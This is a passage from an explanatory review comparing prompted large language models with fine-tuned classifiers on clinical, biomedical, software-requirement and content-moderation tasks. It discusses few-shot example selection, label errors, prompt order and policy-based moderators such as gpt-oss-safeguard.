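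Flan-T5 had perfect precision, with no false alarms on 285 negative summaries, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. This is because when no errors appear in $n$ cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$. At a 1% false-alarm rate and the same recall, precision would be only 42% for a condition that affects 1% of patients.

A mediocre classifier can still speed up labelling. At 1% prevalence, an expert reading random notes at the pace of Edwards and colleagues' expert would need about 159 hours to find 50 positive ones. If the model above flags notes first, the expert would need to read only about 325, which would take just over ten hours. But these 50 cases are all ones the prompt could already find. A model tuned on them may miss the same kinds of cases as the prompt, and a test set built from them cannot reveal what the prompt missed. Checking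 for missed cases is slow, because only about one unflagged note in 940 describes the condition.

### Classifying papers and answering medical questions

Biomedical papers avoid the privacy problem, and general models have probably seen many of them. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu et al., 2025) compared prompted models with the best published tuned models on 12 datasets. Two are classification datasets in which a paper can have several labels. The labels for abstracts in Hallmarks of Cancer are ten biological features of cancer, and the labels for COVID-19 papers in LitCovid are seven topics, such as treatment and diagnosis. Two others are for question answering. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, and PubMedQA contains research questions, each about an abstract.

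| Task | Measure | Tuned model | GPT-4, no demonstrations | GPT-4, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallmarks of Cancer | Macro-F1 | 0.888 | 0.711 | 0.710 |
| LitCovid | Macro-F1 | 0.892 | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| MedQA | Accuracy | 0.420 | 0.716 | 0.765 |
| PubMedQA | Accuracy | 0.734 | 0.628 | 0.758 |

GPT-4 trailed the tuned models by 18 to 30 points on classification but, with five demonstrations, led on both question-answering tasks. Its lead on MedQA is somewhat exaggerated, because the tuned model was built for questions with four options and Chen and colleagues tested it on questions with five.

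The split probably arises because any good textbook would support the answer to an exam question, and a large model has learned from many textbooks. But whether a paper belongs under "treatment" depends partly on how LitCovid's curators define that category, which a small model can learn from their labels.

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 much less in classification than in question answering. Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing*, repeated the classification tests with the same prompts. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.770 on Hallmarks of Cancer and 0.661 on LitCovid, gains of 5 or 6 points over GPT-4. On MedQA, a question-answering test, it scored 0.956, a gain of 19 points. Hallmarks of Cancer has only 1,108 training papers, so about a thousand labelled papers were enough to train a model that still scored well above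 GPT-5.

GPT-4's LitCovid score rose to 0.706, narrowing the gap, when Chen and colleagues gave it the five labelled papers most similar to each new one. But they picked those papers from a training set of 24,960, so this version of few-shot prompting still requires a large labelled dataset.

Demonstrations matter even more when the categories are purely conventional. *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification* (2026) tested models on assigning billing codes to radiology reports. GPT-5's F1 was 11% with an instruction alone and 58% with demonstrations. A group of five fine-tuned models reached 70%.

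Some of the errors attributed to prompted models may be errors in the labels. In *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), medical experts reviewed questions on which the models had been marked wrong and found outdated standards, questions with several valid answers and labelling mistakes. This review covered only question answering, so it cannot explain the gap on classification. For classifying documents, the paper recommends prompting while labels are scarce or the categories are still changing, and a fine-tuned BERT model once the categories are stable and the volume is high.

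### Prompted models that predict deaths

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with notes from a Boston hospital. It compared 15 generative language models with five BERT-style ones. In the most realistic task, models used notes from a patient's first 24 hours in hospital to estimate the risk that the patient would die there. The tuned models were trained on data from 8,750 patients, 863 of whom died. The leading prompted models were given instructions but no labelled examples. All were tested on the same 200 patients, 20 of whom died.

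The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Model | Trained on the task? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 90.8% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Think | No | 88.4% |
| GatorTron (best tuned model) | Yes | 88.0% |

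GatorTron scored lower even though its pretraining included notes from the same database. Prompted models also did best at using the discharge summary to predict readmission within 30 days, with a top score of 87.6%. A third task was to determine from the discharge summary whether the patient had died, and the best prompted model scored 97.9%. Zhu and colleagues deleted words such as "deceased", but doctors write these summaries after the outcome, so other clues remain. Zhu and colleagues report that the leading prompted models beat GatorTron by a wide margin on both the readmission and death tasks.

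The paper describes the prompted models as decisively better, which is too strong for the first task. With 20 deaths and 180 survivors, there are 3,600 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked only about 100 more of them correctly than GatorTron did. By a standard approximation, each score has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. But three prompted models scored higher than the best tuned one, and the other two tasks also favour the prompted models. Together, these results suggest that prompted models can at least match models tuned on thousands of patients on these tasks.

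The task probably helped, because judging who is likely to die draws on general medical knowledge and death is not a category that depends on a local codebook. The prompted models were also much stronger than those in the Chilean and psychiatric studies. Size or later training seems to matter, because *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2026) found that, without fine-tuning on the task, models with 1 and 7 billion parameters made predictions from clinical notes that were close to or below chance.

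AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients and does not depend on how common deaths are, so a model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. A hospital would still have to choose a cut-off and work out the precision at its own death rate. Clinicians also examined the models' explanations for 60 false alarms from several tasks and found wrong or invented facts in 28% of them.

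DeepSeek's open models did as well as OpenAI's. This may be the most useful finding for hospitals that cannot send notes outside, because they can run the open models on their own machines. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, though, that very large models will be impractical for some hospitals.

### The pattern across 65 studies

Sakai and Lam reviewed 65 studies published between 2020 and September 2024. Fine-tuning was the most common approach, used in 35 studies, while 17 used prompting. All the studies measured some form of accuracy, and Sakai and Lam conclude that large language models consistently beat traditional machine learning. This is not evidence for prompting, because they count BERT and its variants as large language models.

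Their breakdown by type of task is more informative, since it records only the best-performing models in each paper. Commercial models such as GPT-4 most often performed best when there were two categories (44%) or when each text had exactly one of several labels (31%). When a text could have several labels, BERT variants made up half of the best-performing models. This fits the break-even study, in which small tuned models needed the most labels to overtake prompting on two-category tasks. It also fits the results on Hallmarks of Cancer, LitCovid and the billing codes, where texts can have several labels and tuned models still outperformed GPT-5.

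## Software requirements: short technical sentences and the choice of examples

Software requirements are as technical as many clinical notes, but they are written in full sentences with little shorthand. They are also short, so a prompt can hold many examples. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) tested how many examples to include and how to choose them. With 10 to 20 selected examples, a small prompted model narrowly beat the best fine-tuned model at separating two kinds of requirement. Prompting did worse than fine-tuning when there were twelve kinds, and adding more examples often lowered the score. The selected examples came from a labelled pool that may have been as large as the fine-tuned model's training set.

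### Functional and non-functional requirements

A requirement states what a program must do or how well it must do it. "The system shall email a receipt after each purchase" is a functional requirement. "The receipt shall arrive within ten seconds" is a non-functional requirement, specifically one about performance. Other non-functional types include security, usability and maintainability.

Tang and colleagues used two datasets. PROMISE has 625 sentences, of which 255 are functional and the rest belong to eleven non-functional types. PURE has 6,118 sentences, averaging about 15 words, labelled only as functional or non-functional. They prompted three large models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3) and four small ones with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model between 0 and 160 demonstrations, whereas a prompt containing a court opinion had room for only 15.

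They report weighted F1, which is the average of the categories' F1 scores, weighted by category size. Unlike macro-F1, it can hide poor results on rare categories.

### Choosing demonstrations by word overlap

The simplest way to choose demonstrations is at random. Tang and colleagues also tried two ways of finding labelled sentences similar to the one the model has to classify. The first uses a sentence encoder, as SetFit does, and picks the sentences whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the new one. The second, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), compares the words themselves and gives rare words more weight. In a simple version, the weight of word $t$ in sentence $d$ is

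$$w_{t,d} = f_{t,d} \times \log_2\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where $f_{t,d}$ is how often the word occurs in the sentence, $N$ is the number of sentences in the pool and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word.

Suppose the new sentence is "The system shall encrypt stored messages" and the pool contains four (invented) labelled sentences:

| Labelled sentence | Category | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The system shall encrypt stored files | Security | 0.68 |
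| The system shall encrypt all messages | Security | 0.47 |
| The system shall display all messages | Functional | 0.17 |
| The system shall respond within seconds | Performance | 0 |

"The", "system" and "shall" occur in all four sentences, so their weight is $\log_2(4/4) = 0$. "Encrypt" and "messages" each occur in two sentences and get a weight of 1. "Stored" and "files" each occur in one and get a weight of 2. The new sentence has the weights 1 for "encrypt", 2 for "stored" and 1 for "messages". The first labelled sentence has 1 for "encrypt", 2 for "stored" and 2 for "files". Multiplying the weights of the shared words and adding the products gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths, √6 and 3, gives a cosine similarity of 0.68. If the prompt has room for two demonstrations, they are the two security requirements.

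TF-IDF cannot recognise synonyms, so "scramble" would not match "encrypt". It still worked best for six of the seven models on PROMISE, perhaps because requirements repeat the same technical terms. Only Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, did best with random examples.

Similar examples may help partly by narrowing the categories. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested this on Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Adding the most similar labelled examples raised its accuracy by 7.7 points on three public datasets. When Bodner replaced these examples with random ones from the same categories, accuracy was only 1.8 points lower. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model which categories are likely, but identifying those categories also requires a pool of labelled examples.

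### Two categories and twelve

Tang and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning by dividing PROMISE into ten parts and testing on each in turn. The table shows weighted F1 multiplied by 100.

| Model | Use of labelled sentences | Two categories | Twelve categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRCBERT, large | Fine-tuning | 94 | 96 |
| PRCBERT, base | Fine-tuning | 92 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Selected demonstrations | 95 | 86 |
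| DeepSeek-V3 | Selected demonstrations | 95 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | Selected demonstrations | 93 | 76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Selected demonstrations | 48 | 71 |

On the two-category task, Llama 3.1 8B beat the best tuned model by one point. One point is about six of the 625 sentences, and the margin of error on a score of 95 is nearly 2 points. Tang and colleagues also took the tuned models' scores from earlier papers, which may have divided the data differently. An older decision tree built on processed text also scored 94, so this task doesn't separate the methods well.

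Prompting may not have reduced the amount of labelling needed. Tang and colleagues do not give the size of the pool from which they selected demonstrations, but they held out one tenth of PROMISE for testing, which left up to about 560 labelled sentences. A tuned model in the same test could train on the same 560. On PURE, they held out a fifth of the sentences, so the pool could have contained about 4,900. They also chose the number of demonstrations for each model by its score on labelled test sentences.

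With twelve categories, the best prompted model was four points behind the best tuned one, and Llama 3.1 8B was ten points behind. Results were worst for rare types. Llama 3.1 8B found 35% of the maintainability requirements, and GPT-4o found 40% of the fault tolerance requirements.

The original labels follow an old version of an international standard for software quality. Tang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o had learned a newer version, which may explain its low score. They relabelled PROMISE to match the 2023 version, and GPT-4o then scored 90.5, the best of the seven models. However, they also reduced the twelve categories to nine and removed some ambiguous ones, which would have made the task easier anyway. After the change, all seven models reached their best scores with fewer examples, which fits the idea that examples matter less when the categories match what a model has already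 learned.

### When more examples lowered the score

Tang and colleagues call the drop in performance from too many examples "over-prompting". On PURE, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-3-4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and slowly declined with more. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start, and only Mistral-7B kept improving.

The losses were larger with twelve categories. The performance of both Llama models and Gemma-3-4B fell sharply as the prompt grew, while that of the two GPT models stayed roughly steady. DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model needs about 8 billion parameters to use many examples well, but the 7-billion-parameter Mistral improved steadily on PURE.

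Two other explanations seem plausible. TF-IDF puts the most similar sentences in the prompt first, so a longer prompt includes less relevant ones. Some of the loss also came from the form of the answers, since Llama 3.2 3B often assigned several categories to one requirement.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, found a similar loss with a model of similar size, Qwen3-8B. On five datasets of sentiment, hate speech and offensive language, its accuracy was 7 points higher with no demonstrations than with five per category. All five tasks are familiar, and demonstrations help least on familiar tasks.

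### Up to eight examples on news articles

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) looked more closely at small numbers of examples, testing five models on 200 articles from AG News, the dataset with four news topics. The scores are macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
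| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

Dwivedi and Soni describe four patterns. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini did well without examples and improved slightly with them, but with only 200 articles the gains could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B needed one example to do the task properly and got worse at eight. Llama 4 Scout did best with no examples and was erratic when given any. Llama 3.3 70B also did best with none, dropped 27 points at two examples and then partly recovered.

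The patterns may be due to this set-up as much as to the models. One, two or three examples cannot cover four topics, so a model may limit its answers to the topics shown. That would explain why Llama 3.3 70B did worst with two examples and better with five, but not why the performance of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at eight. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the longer prompt overwhelmed that model, but eight short articles take up a tiny fraction of the 128,000 tokens it accepts, and in the requirements study the same model did best with 10 to 20 examples.

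Scoring caused an even larger error. The first scoring program could not find the topic in 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers when the prompt had five examples, because the model often wrote a sentence instead of just the topic. A corrected version found the topic in nearly all of them, which raised the score from 25.6 to 78.5. With no examples, the correction raised the score by 11 points. The corrected version takes the first topic name it finds, so it could still misread an answer that mentions two.

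### What demonstrations teach

The jump from 52.5 to 86.5 after one example suggests that Llama 3.1 8B could already recognise news topics and mainly needed to see how to answer. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this idea directly in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They put 16 labelled examples in the prompt, then replaced each label with a random one from the categories. Across six language models, each used in two ways, this usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification.

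Replacing the example texts in the prompt with unrelated sentences lowered the scores of several of the models by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the category names with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text in the usual way. Most of the benefit of the examples therefore came from showing the category names, the kind of text and the layout, and much less came from showing which text belonged in which category. This supports the view that examples help a model recognise a task it has already learned.

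Larger models do learn from the labels themselves. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead of randomising them, marking every positive review in the prompt as negative and every negative review as positive. A model that follows the examples should then answer the opposite of the truth. Small models largely ignored the reversal. The accuracy of a larger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was following the reversed labels most of the time. The large models could also learn meaningless category names, such as "foo" and "bar", from the examples with little loss of accuracy.

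Random and reversed labels test different things, which partly explains the disagreement. Random labels give a model no rule to follow, so it relies on what it already knows, whereas reversed labels follow a consistent rule.

Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow example labels that contradicted what they had learned. When every example label was reversed, the original PaLM model's accuracy on the correct labels fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never scored clearly below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training that restored the ability to follow reversed labels on some datasets. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the reversed labels only about half the time on two sentiment tasks, no better than guessing. However, *Understanding In-Context Learning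 Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with just over a billion parameters learned reversed labels on some tasks, so size is not the only factor.

In the aircraft workshop, an example that labels a loose screw "missing" can probably teach a capable model the rule. A rule that contradicts the ordinary meaning of a category name is harder to teach, and renaming the category may work better than adding examples. Bodner found that adding a one-line description of each option raised Jev's accuracy by 25 points when the options had invented names, but made almost no difference when the names were clear.

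### Wrong labels in the pool

A model that follows its examples will also follow any wrong labels in them. Bodner tested Jev on easy texts, with three correctly labelled examples in each prompt, and Jev classified about 92% of the texts correctly. Mislabelling one, two or all three examples lowered accuracy by 2.9, 11.4 and 38.2 percentage points respectively.

In a more realistic test, Bodner mislabelled 30% of the whole pool and let the similarity search pick examples as usual. Jev lost 3.9 points when the wrong labels were random and 7.0 when they were plausible alternatives, the kind of error a tired annotator might make. Six other models of the same type lost 12.6 points on average, and four of them did worse than with no examples. A general chat model lost 11.7. These losses are much larger than those Min and colleagues found, probably because the mislabelled examples closely resemble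 the text being classified, so the model tends to copy their labels.

Bodner's results also allow a rough comparison of label quality with quantity. On two of the datasets, increasing the pool from 20 to 100 labelled examples per category raised the gain from examples by about one point, from 3.6 to 4.7. Plausible errors in 30% of the labels caused a loss of seven points, although that figure includes a third dataset. This favours the claim that quality matters more, but 30% is a high error rate. At 10%, the loss was 1.8 points, which is closer to the effect of the larger pool.

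Checking a random tenth of the contaminated pool recovered less than a point. In a test with three examples, deleting an example did 13 points less harm on average than leaving it in with a wrong label. It is therefore better to drop an example than to keep it with a doubtful label.

### Order and format

The order of the examples affects accuracy. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples per task, each in ten different orders. Reordering the same examples changed accuracy by about 2.0 points (one standard deviation), and using a different set changed it by about 2.3. Testing candidate orders on about 250 labelled texts was enough to find a nearly optimal one, but the best order for one dataset was no better than average on another. A user who tunes the order of eight examples may therefore need thirty times as many labelled texts.

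Recent large models are also sensitive to the order of examples. Wang and colleagues gave ten of them 25 examples of film-review sentences rated on a five-point scale, and arranged the examples in four ways. The share of predictions that changed in at least one arrangement ranged from 10% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 33% (Llama 4 Maverick). Many of these changes may be between neighbouring ratings, and a changed prediction isn't always worse. But moving the examples after the text to be classified lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 26 points.

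Small changes in layout can also affect accuracy. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites earlier work in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters moved accuracy by up to 76 points on some models, and notes that stronger models are less affected. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, replacing a colon and space with a space or a tab lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points. Politeness and invented personas seem to matter less. Bodner found that they changed Jev's accuracy by well under a point.

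### Hundreds or thousands of examples

GPT-3's context window held only about 2,000 tokens, but many current models have windows of more than 100,000, enough for almost the whole labelled part of PURE. Many-shot prompting uses this space for hundreds or thousands of demonstrations.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested prompts with many examples on five datasets of questions and customer requests with 6 to 151 categories. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 by 36.8 points on average. It reached 88% on the banking queries with 77 categories, where GPT-3 had done badly in RAFT. Reordering the examples changed fewer than half as many predictions at 1,000 examples as at 10. However, grouping the examples by category instead of mixing them lowered accuracy by 25.7 points in a test with 151 categories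 and 1,169 examples.

These gains seem to contradict the over-prompting results, but the experiments differed. Bertsch and colleagues restricted the models to valid category names, so a long prompt could not cause malformed answers. The number of categories also differed, and ten examples cannot illustrate 151 of them. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of texts that promote illegal goods and services, likewise found that using more than 16 to 32 examples helped little with two categories but was necessary with many.

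Bertsch and colleagues think a long prompt works mainly because the model can find the few examples that resemble the new text. Performance hardly changed when they prevented examples far apart in the prompt from influencing one another. Selecting similar examples beforehand helped a lot in short prompts, but by less than 5 points with 1,500 examples on the banking queries. *AdapShot* (2026) cites a related finding that models could handle 64,000 tokens when finding similar examples, but some got worse at 16,000 when they had to combine information from all the examples.

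Many-shot prompting replaces the training run, but someone still has to label the thousand examples, so it doesn't replace the labelled dataset. With the same labels, prompting and fine-tuning often performed similarly. Prompting generally did better than a light form of fine-tuning when labels were scarce, and on the dataset with 151 categories it never did worse with the same number of examples. On most datasets, full fine-tuning on far more examples than a prompt could hold did best.

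The models in those tests had about 7 billion parameters. Bertsch and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from the dataset with 151 categories. Accuracy rose at first but soon levelled off, and some of the gain came from producing fewer invalid category names. Stronger models may therefore benefit less from a thousand examples on tasks like these. Customer requests do not test unfamiliar local categories, so it is less clear how stronger models would perform on those.

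Long prompts are also expensive to run. A labelled banking query is about 27 tokens long, so a thousand add about 27,000 tokens to every request. A service can process a fixed set of examples once and store the result, but the model still has to attend to all of them each time. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) combines a large stored set with a few similar examples chosen for each new text. This method matched or beat the best alternative for choosing examples and cost as little as a tenth as much to run, but it needs just as many labels.

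## Content moderation from a written policy

Content moderation depends on local conventions as much as legal coding does, but its rules change more often and can be very long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's. A model prompted with the policy can apply a new rule as soon as someone edits the text, which is a good reason to use prompting even where a trained classifier would be more accurate. In 2026 tests, however, prompted models often mishandled exceptions, and a trained classifier clearly beat gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's model for policy-based moderation.

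### How gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model, in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The user supplies a written policy and a text. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies and then gives a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests, for example, that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating.

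A conventional safety classifier learns the policy only from texts that people have labelled under it. If the forum later decides to allow cheating in single-player games, some of the old labels become wrong, so the forum has to relabel those posts and retrain the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum adds a sentence to the policy instead, but it still needs some labelled posts to check that the new sentence works.

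*GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a guide to the model of the same name, recommends a prompt with an instruction, definitions, lists of what does and does not break the rules, and four to six short labelled examples. This is few-shot prompting that relies mostly on the instructions.

OpenAI lists four situations that favour this approach:

- The harm is new or changing, so the policy has to adapt quickly.
- The subject is too subtle for a small classifier.
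- The developer has too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk.
- Accurate labels with explanations matter more than speed.

The approach still relied on labels at an earlier stage, so its users, like FLAN's, benefit from labels that others produced. It comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained to label texts under given policies by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. OpenAI does not say how many expert judgements this took. For a similar model with 3 billion parameters, *Shieldstral* (2026) reports about 54.1 million training samples, some collected and some generated.

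### Getting every policy right

In the main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy. The other two tests used public datasets: a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, and ToxicChat, a collection of users' messages to a chatbot.

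| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Multi-policy accuracy is low partly because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a model is right under each policy with probability $a$ and its errors are independent, it is right under all $k$ policies with probability $a^k$. A score of 46.3% would then mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so the score is more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often a model will err on a single policy.

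The extra training raised the larger model's multi-policy accuracy 14 points above that of gpt-oss-120b, the general model it came from. It made much less difference on the two public datasets.

None of these tests includes a classifier trained on labels for the same policy, so they do not show whether prompting can replace a large labelled dataset. But OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for complex risks.

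PPC Land, a trade publication, describes a Meta paper in which models trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred labelled examples often matched models fine-tuned on tens of thousands.

### One sentence, two readings

Suppose the forum's policy is "Remove posts that explain how to cheat", which leaves it unclear whether exploiting a bug in the game counts as cheating. The table shows how three invented posts would be classified under each reading, and how they could be classified after the forum adds two borderline examples.

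| Post | Only outside software counts | Any bug counts | With two borderline examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Install AimPro and it aims for you." | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| "Jump at the corner behind the mill and you'll fall through the wall and reach the treasure first." | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| "Jump off the cart and you can glitch onto the castle roof. Great view!" | Keep | Remove | Keep |

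The first borderline example, "Unplug during a trade and you keep both the sword and the money", is labelled a violation. The second, "Walk backwards into the fountain and your character floats", is labelled acceptable. Both describe bugs, but only the first gives a player an advantage over others. A model that picks up this difference would remove the treasure post and keep the roof post. Neither reading of the sentence would have led it to do both.

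Two examples can't fully determine the rule, because a model might instead conclude that only bugs involving money are forbidden. Once the forum notices the distinction, it can state the distinction in the policy.

The same problem occurs with real policies. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models treat reclaimed slurs, points out that written rules cannot anticipate every case, so the model has to resolve ambiguity itself. Majumdar and colleagues gave two open models Bluesky's full policy and a crude post that insulted Christ. One labelled the post intolerance because it targeted Christians, and the other labelled it rude because of its language. When two of the researchers reviewed disagreements like this one, they often differed over which model had decided better (kappa = 0.27).

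Writing a clear policy takes expertise too. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies because even experienced teams often struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a 9-billion-parameter model for applying policies, describes a way to find unclear cases with little manual work. The model labels the same texts under two wordings of the policy, and people review only the texts whose labels differ.

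### Adding decided cases to the rules

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured how much a model gains from seeing past decisions as well as written rules. They gave Jev, the commercial model that Bodner tested, a message and the rules that applied to it, and asked it to name the broken rule or answer that none was broken. In a second version, the prompt also contained the five most similar messages that moderators or annotators had already labelled.

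| Test | Rules alone | Rules and five decided cases |
|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Reddit, published test set | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% |

Half of the Reddit comments were acceptable, so always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%. With the rules alone, Jev scored about the same. The decided cases helped in all three tests, but they came from pools of thousands of labelled messages. Laya, a similar model, gained about 9 points on the Facebook policy but almost nothing on Reddit.

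Google uses this kind of retrieval to keep up with new violations in advertising. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to add relevant labelled examples, and some reasoning about them, to the prompt. If reviewers discover a new type of scam, they can add a few labelled cases to the pool, and the system will retrieve them when a similar advertisement arrives. Li and colleagues report that Google can act against new patterns within days. Google's public summary gives no accuracy figures.

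According to Google's *How automation is used in content moderation*, people still review the advertisements that need more judgement, and their decisions become labelled training data for its models.

*Case as Judge* (2026) compares prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval on a moderation task with four harmful categories and a safe one. Average recall was 52% for zero-shot prompting, 68% for prompting with a fixed set of demonstrations and 82% for fine-tuning. Two methods that looked up similar labelled cases reached 85% and 90%, the latter with the paper's own method, which chooses the label by a vote among the 16 most similar cases.

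Examples can also replace most of the written policy. On 1,000 random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with short label descriptions and ten typical examples of each category. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22 because it missed most of the harmful posts. Only about 27 of the posts were harmful, so these scores are imprecise. With Gemini, using examples cost nearly three times as much as using the full policy, partly because many examples contained images.

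Majumdar and colleagues found that choosing the examples most similar to each post made results worse, because the models flagged too many posts. The likely reason is that these similar examples were all violations, and the only acceptable posts in the prompt came from organisations such as news outlets and universities. The prompt therefore contained no borderline posts that were allowed. Mazzoni and Failla used the same collection of posts but retrieved both safe and unsafe cases, and Jev's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7%.

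### Whether the model follows an edit

Changing the policy is useful only if the model then changes its answers. *LPG* (2026) tests this by deleting only the rule that a text breaks, which makes "safe" the correct label. Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply policies, switched in only 36%. The models tested were small and did not include gpt-oss-safeguard. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, had more success with hate speech, where they changed which groups the policy protected without retraining the model.

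Policies with exceptions are harder still to apply. For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and wrote three policies for each. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions. On the gaming forum, one exception might be "bugs in single-player games are exempt". The third expresses similar rules through invented concepts that could not have been in any model's training data. The scores show how often a model identified all the broken rules and no others.

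| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

A score of 38.6% on 16 rules corresponds to about 94% accuracy per rule by the formula above, so the first column is less alarming than it looks. The fall to 2.0% is a weakness, but most of it disappeared when the model judged one rule at a time and was given the exceptions related to that rule. This suggests that the model can apply an exception but has trouble applying nearly 30 interacting rules at once. Judging each rule separately requires running the model nearly 30 times per text.

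These scores may be somewhat too low, because language models wrote the policies and supplied the reference labels. Experts who checked a sample agreed with more than 90% of the results, but even a few wrong labels lower an exact-match score considerably. Scores also vary between benchmarks. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter model that identified the complete set of broken rules 77.1% of the time on a benchmark introduced in the same paper.

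### Against a classifier trained on one policy

Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Iris Content Guard*. Their company, Reflection, trained a classifier to apply a policy with 14 categories of harm, using 60,361 labelled records and another 106,978 for which a larger model had estimated the probability of each category. All the models classified requests to chatbots and the chatbots' responses, but only the prompted models received the written policy as input.

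| Model | F1, requests | F1, responses | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard (trained) | 88.8% | 89.0% | 78.6% | 93.2% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 80.3% | 46.6% | 31.0% | 5.3 |
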